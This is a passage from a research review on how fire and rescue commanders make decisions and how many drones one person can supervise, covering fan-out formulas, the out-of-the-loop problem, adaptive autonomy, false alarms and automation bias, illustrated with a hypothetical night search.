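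The footage can't settle this because it doesn't record unspoken thoughts. The officers in Klein's interviews denied considering alternatives, which seems to support the first reading, but a person can have a plan without comparing it with another. At a car crash, one of those officers imagined at least twice how his crew would push back the severed roof and lift the driver out before he gave the order. A helmet camera would have recorded a few seconds of silence and an instruction. Some of the apparently missing plans may have been brief mental rehearsals like this.

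The two readings have the same practical result for everyone else at the incident. Cohen-Hatton and Honey point out that a commander can share a plan effectively only by making it explicit. A crew that hears only the order does not know what the order is meant to achieve or what would make it a mistake.

### Three questions before acting

Cohen-Hatton and Honey then tested whether training could bring plans into the open. They taught commanders to ask themselves three questions, called decision controls, before acting:

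- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

The training took about an hour. Commanders watched clips of a floodwater rescue and said what they would do next, referring to the questions. A comparison group watched the same clips but worked from standard guidance. Both groups then commanded simulated incidents.

The first experiment simulated a house fire, a road collision and a skip fire that spread to a shop in virtual reality. The second recreated all three on a training ground, with real crews and a fire engine. In the third, the researchers set fire to a disused building and sent commanders to it as if to an emergency. At planned moments in each scenario, something unexpected happened, such as the water supply failing, and the researchers timed the response.

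| | Virtual reality | Training ground | Live burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| After assessing, standard group | Mostly acted | Mostly acted | Mostly acted |
| After assessing, group with the three questions | Mostly planned | No clear preference | No clear preference |
| Average signs of anticipation, standard group | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Average signs of anticipation, group with the questions | 11.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
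| Average response to surprises, standard group | 5.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Average response to surprises, group with the questions | 4.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

In all three settings, the questions made commanders significantly less likely to go straight from assessment to action. The questions also led commanders to say more about how the incident might develop, which is the third level of situational awareness, but this increase was not significant on the training ground, where each group had only five people.

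None of the differences in response time was significant, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the questions did not generally slow people down. That is reasonable for the first two experiments, in which the trained group was slightly faster. At the live burn, the most realistic of the three, the trained group took 1.2 seconds longer on average, and 24 people are too few to rule out a small real delay. A delay of about a second could matter to a crew in a room about to burst into flames, but it is unimportant when a commander is deciding where to send a search party.

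It is less certain that the training changed how commanders thought. They took the test soon after an exercise in which they practised answering the questions aloud, so they may have learned to voice plans they would have made anyway. Voicing those plans would still help their crews, but Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of better communication and do not know whether the decisions improved.

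British guidance now includes the three questions. NFCC's *Decision-making* sets out a process that runs from situation to plan, then through the decision controls to action. It accepts that a commander may respond to a cue by going directly from situation to action, but says the commander should still ask the questions first if feasible, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. One of the "decision traps" it warns about is acting on a single cue without considering the overall picture.

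### When commanders cannot commit

Commanders can also fail by thinking for too long. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, describe people who keep assessing the situation, generating options and evaluating them until the chance to act has passed, even though no more useful information is available. They call this decision inertia. It differs from avoiding a decision because the person is working hard on the problem and knows that delay is dangerous.

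For an earlier study, *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* (2017), Power and Alison interviewed 31 senior commanders in the north-west of England, 15 of them from fire services, about difficult decisions that would have been hard to reverse. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to avoid making things worse, and they could imagine terrible results from both acting and waiting. These ranged from immediate harm, such as a firefighter's death, to lawsuits, public criticism or professional embarrassment years later.

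Both too little and too much information made decisions harder. Fire commanders rely heavily on what they can see, so they found it especially difficult to command from a distance using other people's reports. When they had a lot of fast-changing information, they struggled to tell which parts mattered. Waiting for a complete picture was not a solution either. One police commander said, "I've never been to an incident where I felt I've had enough information".

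The interviews also showed that commanders coped well with colleagues they knew to be unreliable, because they gave the job to someone else. They had more trouble when they didn't know whether they could rely on a colleague, because the uncertainty distracted them from the emergency.

These findings describe what commanders remember and how they explain it. Power and Alison chose not to count how often each difficulty came up, so the interviews cannot show how common inertia is. The commanders said that experience and a sense of responsibility helped them overcome it, but the study did not test this.

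*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) studied emergency teams responding to a simulated plane crash over a city. According to Power and Alison's account, inertia set in when goals were unclear, several teams were involved and nobody had set a deadline. Teams kept collecting information within their own service instead of coordinating with the others.

Differences between the incidents studied can explain why Klein's interviews found rapid decisions and later research found inertia. Klein's officers were mostly fighting fires of a familiar type, with one obvious thing to try first. Power and Alison asked about especially challenging decisions, and their sample included riots, terrorism and collapsed buildings. Klein's pumping station fire, where experienced chiefs debated for days, looks much more like the cases in the later research.

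### Departing from procedure

Standard operating procedures spare commanders some of this deliberation by prescribing actions. Because procedures can't cover everything, British guidance has allowed commanders to depart from them under certain conditions, such as when doing so could save a life. The guidance called this operational discretion, and it was meant for rare or unprecedented emergencies, such as the Grenfell Tower fire. On its current page, the NFCC uses the term "professional judgment", which commanders can exercise when procedures do not cover a situation or when following them could lead to a bad outcome.

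Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, tested whether commanders use discretion when they should. They put 43 experienced commanders from 15 UK fire services through two simulated incidents on the same day. In one, five young children had fallen into a deep sinkhole in a remote place. The procedure was to wait for a specialist rope rescue team, but the danger to the children justified departing from it, for example by lowering a firefighter on equipment that could not bring the firefighter back up. The other was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, with nobody in danger. The procedure required two crews with hoses, one to fight the fire and the other to protect their way out, and nothing justified sending one crew alone.

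More commanders used discretion at the flat, where the guidance did not allow it, than at the sinkhole, where it did (23 of 43, compared with 10). Only five used discretion at the sinkhole and followed the procedure at the flat, as the guidance intended.

Butler and colleagues suggest that stress explains this. In laboratory studies, acute stress makes people rely more on habits and rules, and the situations where guidance permits discretion are the most stressful. Blood tests suggested that the sinkhole was more stressful. The commanders' own ratings supported this only weakly, as they were clearly higher for the sinkhole at just one of four points.

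With only two scenarios, though, the effect of stress is hard to separate from the other differences between them. A fire in a flat is routine work, and an officer who has dealt with many of them may feel safe leaving out a step. Sending a firefighter into a hole with no sure way of getting them out is much riskier. Commanders may also leave out a step without much deliberation. Butler and colleagues recorded whether commanders departed from the procedure, which doesn't show how carefully they thought about it.

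### What a swarm might change

None of these studies involved a swarm, so applying them to sensing swarms requires inference. They suggest that an alert on a screen could trigger action in the same way as smoke under the eaves. In the night search, the commander hears "Possible casualty, quarry, east side" and sends eight people. The commander goes straight from assessment to action, as commanders did in the helmet-camera recordings, and this may well be the right response.

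Experts can respond quickly to a cue because experience has taught them what it means and when to doubt it. Klein and colleagues describe an officer at a factory fire who knew that the smoke should turn whitish within a minute if his hoses were hitting the right place. When his crew reported that the roof felt spongy, he climbed up to check, because every roof feels spongy to a beginner. Few commanders are likely to have learned in this way what a score of 0.62 means in freezing woodland, and this commander isn't told the score. The flag may prompt the commander to respond as quickly as an expert would, but without knowing when to doubt it.

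Mistakes may also be harder to notice from the command vehicle. The officer who escaped the collapsing floor could feel the heat and hear how quiet the house was. A commander watching a map turn green after three passes has no such cues that something is wrong. The second decision control might partly make up for this. Before sending the team, the commander could say, "I expect them to reach the tree by five to eleven and find someone lying there. If they don't, they go back to the pasture." Everyone would then know what result should change the plan.

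More data could also keep a commander from acting. Suppose the flagged shape is close to the icy edge of the quarry, and sending people there might kill one of them. A commander with one drone and one blurred picture would soon run out of things to check, but with thirty drones, another pass that might settle the matter is always a few minutes away. The commander could keep waiting until the fog comes in at midnight, and it would be hard to tell sensible waiting from inertia. The teams in the simulated plane crash stalled when they had no deadline, so it might help to set one, such as deciding at 22:50 with whatever the drones have found by then.

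More information could still help commanders. One of Klein's officers went down into a restaurant basement to find a fire, then lost time running back up several flights of stairs to fetch the hose crew. A small robot might have saved him the trip. Klein and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that under time pressure, aids that improve a commander's understanding of the situation would help, while aids that offer a list of options would go unused or make performance worse. If they are right, a swarm that shows which ground is still unsearched would be more useful than one that recommends three places to send the walkers.

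The finding about trust suggests that a known weakness in the swarm, such as poor detection under trees, may trouble commanders less than an unknown one. If nobody can tell them the detection rate, they may spend the search wondering whether to believe the map.

Unspoken plans also make a swarm harder to control. Meaningful control requires the swarm to respond to the commander's reasons, which the supervisor has to pass on. If the commander says only "Search the quarry face", the supervisor cannot know whether the drones should look for the man or check the ice for a team about to climb down, and the two tasks need different flight paths and cameras. A bare order may be enough for a crew the commander can see and correct, but a swarm could spend twenty minutes on the wrong task before anyone in the command vehicle noticed.

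A fire service might try to manage these risks with a rule. For example, it could require a second drone to confirm a sighting before anyone goes near the quarry edge, unless someone could die during the wait. If commanders behaved as they did in Butler's simulations, they might do the reverse, skipping confirmation on a routine search and insisting on it when the man was freezing to death. Practising both kinds of case would show whether they do.

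## Laboratory evidence on how many machines one person can supervise

A commander can get a second pass over the quarry face only if the supervisor has time to arrange it, which depends on how often the drones need attention and for how long. For more than twenty years, robotics researchers have used these two measures to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise.

### From neglect time to fan-out

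Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a robot that performs well just after receiving an instruction, then less well as the instruction goes out of date or an obstacle gets in the way. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up, and the person usually spends most of that time thinking rather than pressing buttons.

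Suppose a drone searches acceptably for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. Once the supervisor has helped it, there are 300 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough to help ten other drones. With the first drone, that makes eleven:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 300 / 30 + 1 = 11.

Designers can raise this number by making robots more independent or quicker to instruct, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the supervisor gains nothing. Moving slowly can also increase a robot's neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A fan-out figure is therefore of little use without the performance standard the robots had to meet.

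Fan-out can also be measured directly. Researchers can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, or give one person far too many and count how many are working acceptably at any moment. Either method can underestimate how many robots a person can supervise if the task can't accommodate that many. For example, thirty drones over one small field would get in each other's way however good the supervisor was.

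In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood base their version of the idea on activity time, which is how long a robot acts effectively before it needs a new command. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, still cites that version as the way researchers estimate the maximum number of drones per person.

### The cost of waiting

The basic formula assumes that help arrives the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that robots spend waiting for a person:

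fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds before the supervisor gets to it, fan-out falls from 11 to about 7.7 (300 / 45 + 1). A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulated military mission. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four aircraft that flew themselves between targets. Participants had to approve the use of weapons and change the plans when something unexpected happened, with the help of one of four kinds of software support. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits from not noticing averaged 264 seconds. Waits from not noticing made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

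When the researchers put the waits from the harder session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. It fell least with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

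Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. Cummings and Mitchell also measured not noticing indirectly, by counting the time when an aircraft needed attention and the participant was doing nothing. That would include time the participant spent thinking about the aircraft. Still, the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is large enough that misclassifying some thinking time probably wouldn't reverse it.

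People can also misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work by itself from the time the human thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. The paper's own model predicts that actual fan-out falls further below its potential as the gap between these two times grows. If the supervisor in the example doesn't trust the drones for more than 150 seconds and checks them that often, fan-out drops to 6, although the drones are as capable as before. Too much trust is also harmful, because the supervisor leaves a struggling drone alone.

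*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. Fan-out uses average times, but real times vary, and a good schedule can take advantage of the variation. However, this result comes from mathematics and simulation, and no schedule could have fixed the waits that hurt Cummings and Mitchell's participants most, because the participants didn't know that a machine needed their attention.

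### What an emergency does to the formula

Fan-out works best when the robots are alike and independent and their demands are spread evenly over time. In the night search, fog could reach the whole hillside within a minute. If eleven drones then need 30 seconds of help each, the last one waits five minutes, even though the average demand over the evening might look manageable.

Drones in a swarm are not independent either. Neighbours cover for each other, so helping one drone can create or save work with three others. Interaction times also vary, from a few seconds for a low battery to what might be minutes and two radio calls for a pale shape near an icy edge. The formula also treats all waiting as equally bad, but a minute's delay may do far more harm over the missing man than over empty pasture.

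The supervisor also needs time for other work, such as talking to the commander, but someone working at a fan-out of 11 is busy with the drones every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit to the example reduces the 11 drones to 7.7, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence, even if none of them ever has to wait.

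Small changes in interaction time greatly affect how many drones one person can supervise. About 24 drones are in the air, and each flags a warm shape every ten minutes. If the supervisor can judge a flag in 20 seconds, 30 drones would take up all of the supervisor's time, so 24 is just possible. At 30 seconds per flag, the limit is 20 drones, so with 24 the queue of flags grows all evening.

*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 120 people, few of whom had flown a drone, directed a simulated swarm and decided whether the images it returned showed casualties. On average they found and classified 11.5 targets in 16 minutes, or one every 83 seconds. This is much slower than one every 25 seconds, though it includes the time the drones took to find the targets.

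### Why fan-out is not a span of control

Fan-out is an estimate for a particular machine, task, display and standard of performance, and it changes when any of them does. FEMA's guideline of five subordinates is a rough limit on communication, so comparing it with a fan-out of 11 does not show that robots are about twice as easy to manage as people.

Unsupervised people also behave differently from drones. A sector commander who runs into trouble will usually notice, report it by radio and start dealing with it. Two sector commanders whose crews get in each other's way can resolve the problem between themselves. A leader with five subordinates is also supposed to have time left to think, whereas fan-out describes a supervisor with no spare time.

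A single reporting line for all thirty drones can therefore satisfy the guideline even if the supervisor can cope with only eight drones. Conversely, a supervisor whose drones need almost no help could still be overwhelmed by radio calls from four sectors about what the drones have found.

Fan-out is also harder to apply to swarms. If one command moves the whole group, a larger group does not need more commands, so the formula no longer gives an obvious limit on how many robots one person can supervise. Researchers have tested whether larger swarms are as easy to supervise as smaller ones.

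### Larger and smaller swarms

Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, had 18 people, all under 30, try to keep small wheeled robots inside an arena about the size of a double bed. The arena always held 15 robots, but the number moving varied from one to 15, and those wandered at random. Participants had one button, which made them all turn. Each trial lasted one, three or five minutes.

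People found the task significantly harder and felt more emotionally aroused as the number of moving robots rose, even though the button worked the same way, as a single command to the whole group. Beyond about nine robots, adding another two often made no detectable difference to the difficulty ratings. With only one robot moving, people felt that time passed more slowly, and in most comparisons they reported less "flow", or absorption in the task, so supervising too few active robots may be dull. All these results are ratings of how people felt and do not measure how well they kept the robots in.

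In an emergency, the size of a swarm changes constantly as drones land for batteries, fail or join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how those changes affect people. They recruited 34 members of the public online, 16 for one study and 18 for another. Participants watched seven-second clips in which between 4 and 24 simulated drones, coloured red, blue, green or yellow, flocked across a map. One drone vanished partway through. Participants said what colour it had been and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

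Hunt and colleagues compared clips in which the number of drones had just changed with clips showing the same number without a recent change. After a decrease of two drones, workload ratings tended to stay higher than in the comparison clips, which the researchers call "workload residue". After a small increase, ratings tended to be the same or lower, which they describe as being "eased in". Accuracy hardly changed in either case. With changes of eight or more drones, the workload differences disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

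Hunt and colleagues think a large jump shocks people into a mental reset, and they count this as support for their prediction about large jumps. But they had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, and workload moved closer. All the workload results could also be explained by people giving nearly the same rating as last time when they don't notice a small change. That would look like leftover workload after a decrease and like easing in after an increase. This effect would disappear once the change was too big to miss.

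Hunt and colleagues report averages and standard errors but no significance tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to chance. They also acknowledge that the task is artificial, because software could report a missing drone at once and a real supervisor would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The drop in accuracy after a big increase is the result a fire service should take seriously. If ten drones come back from charging together, it may be worth launching them in twos and threes, at least until someone has tested this with trained supervisors.

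The number of machines may affect a supervisor's workload less than the mental and visual demands of supervising them. Giolando, Smith and Burgess, in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025), modelled the workload of people supervising highly automated delivery drones. The number of aircraft had only a small effect, and other mental and visual demands seemed to explain most of the change in workload. That would help explain why figures from outside the laboratory differ so widely. US rules normally allow a pilot only one small drone at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026) notes, while Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* describes one person supervising more than 100 robots.

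### One pilot, four aircraft and a wildfire

NASA researchers tested software meant to make supervision easier. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire and the strips that bulldozers had cleared to contain it. Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with an automated assistant and two without. In some trials one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the others the weather worsened for all four.

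The assistant gave a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a message when the score changed. At 50 it recommended a response, such as sending a drone back to base, and pilots could ask why. Without the assistant, pilots had the same responses available but had to notice the problem and choose a response themselves.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the failing battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
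| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to act on the weather, among those who did | 67 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Self-rated awareness (maximum 46) | 27.40 | 27.25 |
| Self-rated trust (maximum 5) | 4.33 | 4.55 |
| Self-rated workload | 22.4 | 20.9 |

Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant differences in performance, workload, awareness or trust. They describe the study as exploratory, and only two pilots responded to the battery without the assistant, so the performance times came from very few people. But the first row shows that eight pilots acted on the battery only when they had the assistant, and none did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight changes going the same way would be under 1%.

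The awareness ratings are just as telling. Most pilots missed a failing battery when they worked alone, yet on average they rated their awareness as highly as when they caught it. (A separate question, about whether the control station gave enough awareness to deal with unplanned events, did favour the assistant significantly.)

The experiment doesn't show that pilots would use the assistant wisely, because the assistant's messages were scripted and its advice suited the problem every time. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendation in both kinds of trial. They may have judged it to be right, or they may have been willing to follow any recommendation. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a trial with some bad advice.

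Oregon State University simulated another wildfire, with one certified pilot overseeing four large aircraft assigned to drop water or retardant. The pilot also had to follow spoken orders from the officer coordinating the aircraft and keep clear of other traffic. *Drones for disaster response*, the university's October 2025 account, reports that pilots managed the four aircraft successfully, even in complex situations. Their performance deteriorated when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from different directions. The account omits the scores and the number of pilots, so readers cannot judge from it how serious the deterioration was.

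The main problem in Oregon's simulation was traffic from outside the team. A fan-out estimate wouldn't have predicted this, because it counts only the attention that the supervisor's own aircraft need. A rescue helicopter crossing the night search could occupy the supervisor for several minutes even if all thirty drones were working perfectly.

These studies provide only limited evidence that the limit is four aircraft. A consultant who heard researchers present tests from NASA's Langley centre told Aerospace America that they had firmly indicated that more than four would be a problem, though one of the researchers cautioned that the results might not apply more widely. Cummings and Mitchell, the NASA assistant study and the Oregon simulation also used four aircraft, but the researchers chose that number. None of these studies compared four aircraft with three or eight, so they show what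 can go wrong with four but little about where the limit is.

### Losing readiness

The NASA pilots who missed the battery problem were monitoring aircraft that flew mostly on their own, and they did not rate themselves as overloaded. After passively monitoring an automated system, people are slower to notice that it has failed and less able to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

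Endsley, the engineer who proposed the three levels of awareness, ran the founding experiment with Esin Kiris in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that gives advice by applying stored rules, and then the system failed. People with poorer situational awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended partly on how much control they had kept before it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working things out to receiving the results.

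Other possible causes are that people's attention drifts when little happens, that they come to trust a system that has always worked, and that automation can remove cues they relied on. Over months, they may also lose skills. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the result an automation conundrum, in which better and more reliable automation leaves its overseers less aware and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

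This creates a problem for fan-out. If developers double the drones' neglect time from 300 seconds to 600, with 30 seconds of interaction and 15 of waiting, fan-out should rise from 7.7 to about 14. But if the supervisor also pays less attention and the average wait grows to 60 seconds, fan-out is 600 / 90 + 1, which is 7.7 again. The supervisor can handle no more drones than before, and each failure waits four times as long, on average, for a response.

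How far this happens with real swarms is still uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell found that people lost track of aircraft even when the software handled nearly everything. This fits the theory, but their aircraft operated independently rather than as a swarm. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 papers and warned that a supervisor who only monitors for a long time may drift out of the loop. It also found very little guidance on how to design for this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar problem among programmers, who become distant from the code that AI agents write and find simple faults hard to fix.

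The swarm experiments are too short to settle how many machines one person can supervise. Hunt's clips lasted seven seconds, Kaduk's longest trials lasted five minutes, and even Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted only half an hour. The air search in the night example lasts two hours, and the most important moment could come in the last ten minutes.

One remedy is to leave people with real work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined arrangements between full manual control and full automation, intended to keep people involved so that they stay aware. A swarm supervisor might choose which areas get a second pass, for instance, while the software plans the flights. But people have to be involved in the right task, because Cummings and Mitchell's participants were deeply involved in perfecting their schedules and forgot the aircraft.

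### Letting software move the work

A fixed division of work between supervisor and software can leave the supervisor with too much or too little to do. Adaptive autonomy tries to prevent this by changing the division during the task. The software takes over some decisions when the supervisor seems overloaded and hands some back when the supervisor seems idle. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues suggested in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* that this might help people cope with changes in workload and surroundings.

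The software needs a measure of how busy a person is. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes a multi-drone control station that used the operator's gaze and the state of the aircraft and the mission, and was tested with 30 volunteers. Steane and colleagues describe proposals to use bodily signals to move tasks between people and machines or to bring a person back into the loop.

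Workload may be the wrong thing to measure, though. The NASA pilots rated their workload as low, and most of them still missed the battery. A system that steps in only when workload is high would not have helped them. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared brain recordings with SAGAT scores to look for signs of awareness itself. A reliable signal of awareness would be more useful than a workload signal because it could warn that someone who felt comfortable had lost track.

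The main objection to adaptive autonomy is that the software can take over decisions without the supervisor noticing. Suppose that at 22:40 the supervisor is studying the pale blur by the quarry and their pulse rises. The software judges that they are overloaded and starts dismissing low-scoring flags without asking. Five minutes later their pulse settles and low-scoring flags start appearing again. The supervisor may not know that the software took over, or that it dismissed nine shapes in the wood. The commander certainly won't. If one of the nine was the missing man, the brigade would struggle to identify any person who had decided to dismiss that flag.

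An explanation would help. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* argues that people monitoring a highly autonomous swarm need to see its reasons and confidence level to intervene meaningfully. Adaptive autonomy makes this harder, since the supervisor has to understand both why the drones acted and why the system took over the decision. The explanation also arrives just when the system has estimated that the supervisor has no attention to spare. Asking the supervisor for permission has the same drawback, because every request adds to the interaction time that the system is meant to reduce.

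A fire service could avoid much of this by agreeing beforehand on a rule tied to something everyone can see. For example, when more than six flags are waiting, the software could move those with low scores to a second list, show the change on the screen, and leave them there until a person has looked at them. The supervisor would know why the flags had moved and could move them back. This rule would miss some overload that a heart monitor might catch, but no one would have to wonder whether the software was responding to their heart rate. It would also leave the low-scoring flags in the wood unexamined for a while, so the supervisor or a colleague would need time to go through the second list before the fog came in.

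## Laboratory evidence on alerts and false alarms

A second list for low-scoring flags helps only if someone has time to read it, which depends on how many flags there are and how many are false. Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alerts, because the missing man appears in so few of the images it screens.

### Why most alerts can be false

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 30 drones each screen 30 images a minute for two hours, or 108,000 images in all, assuming none stops to change batteries. The missing man appears in 40 images, and the detector flags 36 of them. The false alarm rate is the share of images without him that the detector also flags.

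| | False alarm rate of 0.1% | False alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 36 | 36 |
| False alerts | 108 | 1,080 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 25% | 3% |
| Average gap between alerts | 50 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Time to check them all, at 20 seconds each | 48 minutes | 6.2 hours |

At the 1% rate, the detector classifies about 99% of the images correctly, but about 97 in every 100 alerts are false. One person would need three times the length of the search to check every alert.

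More generally, suppose that n of N images show the person, the detector flags a share d of those, and the false alarm rate is f. The share of alerts that are true is then

nd / (nd + (N − n)f).

For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate f would have to be about 0.03%, or one false alarm in every 3,000 images. The 288 flags in the night search would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.23%, with one flag in eight showing the man.

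Detectors that do well on standard test images can still have a high false-alarm rate in the field. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites tests by Manzini and Murphy of detectors that matched the best results on such images. In real wilderness, the same detectors mistook tree limbs and rocks for people and missed some of the people who were there.

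Twenty seconds per alert is a plausible checking time. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) asked online workers to find a person in thousands of aerial photographs. They estimated from the response times that someone watching the camera feed of a drone 30 metres up would need about 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres. An alert with a box around the warm shape should be quicker to check, because nobody has to search the whole picture. On the other hand, a supervisor may need longer than the workers did, because they knew that every photograph contained a person and the supervisor has to decide whether there is one.

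### What merging repeated detections changes

A drone that takes a picture every two seconds will photograph the same spot several times as it passes. Suppose the 40 images of the man come from eight passes, with five images in each. If the software merges detections of the same spot within one pass, the 36 true alerts become eight.

How much merging reduces the false alerts depends on what causes them. A warm rock may trigger a false alert in nearly every image of it. If all 1,080 false alerts came in runs like this, merging would leave about 240. The supervisor could check the whole list of 248 alerts in 83 minutes, but still only 3% would be true, because merging would shorten runs of true and false alerts by the same proportion.

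If the false alerts are one-off glitches instead, merging removes none of them. The list has 1,088 entries and takes about six hours to check, and less than 1% of the alerts are true. The software could remove the glitches by requiring a detection in at least two images from the same pass, but it would then also discard the man if a gap in the branches exposed him only briefly.

To predict the supervisor's workload, a service therefore needs to know both the false alarm rate and whether the same false alarms recur. Trials over the same kind of ground could show whether they repeat.

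### Why people stop responding

Alert fatigue and the cry-wolf effect both make people respond less to alerts, and many writers treat them as the same thing. Alert fatigue comes from the number and repetition of alerts, including true ones that don't matter. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust caused by false alarms. Thirty correct warnings about routine battery changes could cause alert fatigue without making anyone doubt the software.

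Much of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. These overrides don't prove fatigue, because a doctor who knows the patient may have good reason to override an alert.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) offers better evidence, drawn from the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They also became less likely to accept one as the share of repeated reminders rose. However, they showed no sign of tiring of a newly introduced alert over time, and workload itself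 had no clear effect.

The finding about repeated alerts is the most useful one for swarms because it gives a reason to merge detections even when the supervisor has time to check them all. The size of the effect will probably be different for swarms. A doctor who gets a prescribing alert has just made the decision in question and has the patient in the room, whereas a swarm supervisor may know nothing about a warm shape except what the alert shows.

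*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports the classic laboratory result on the cry-wolf effect. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

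Responding to alerts only as often as they are true is a poor strategy in a search. If checking an alert takes 20 seconds and ignoring one may lead to a death, the supervisor should check every alert there is time for, even if only 3% are true. A supervisor who checked only 3% of alerts would open about one of the 36 true ones. No student in the experiment faced odds that low, so this extrapolates far beyond the finding, but a tendency to check fewer alerts as the odds fall is worrying.

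Failures can also make people less willing to help a robot. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 81.3% of people who had not seen a robot fail helped it, compared with 59.4% of those who had watched it make two major errors.

*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, examined nearly 500 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts in real air traffic control at five American centres. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly, which contradicts the simple version of the cry-wolf effect. Controllers had often begun to move the aircraft apart before the alert sounded.

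This is less reassuring for swarms, because controllers already have the aircraft on radar and can judge a conflict for themselves, with the alert as a backup. A supervisor whose drones are searching a wood at night often has no sign of a person there except the alert. The students may be a better comparison, because they had little to go on except the alarms' past record.

### Why people accept wrong alerts

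Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it against other available evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right.

When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students working without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. They could have avoided all of these errors by reading the gauges.

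Researchers call the missed events errors of omission and the wrong actions errors of commission. In the night search, the supervisor would make an error of omission by overlooking a man on the live video because the detector had not flagged him. Sending eight people to the quarry because of a high score, when the clip plainly showed a deer, would be an error of commission. Bahodi and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from complacency, a term that researchers studying pilots first used for people who stop monitoring a system carefully because it seems to be working.

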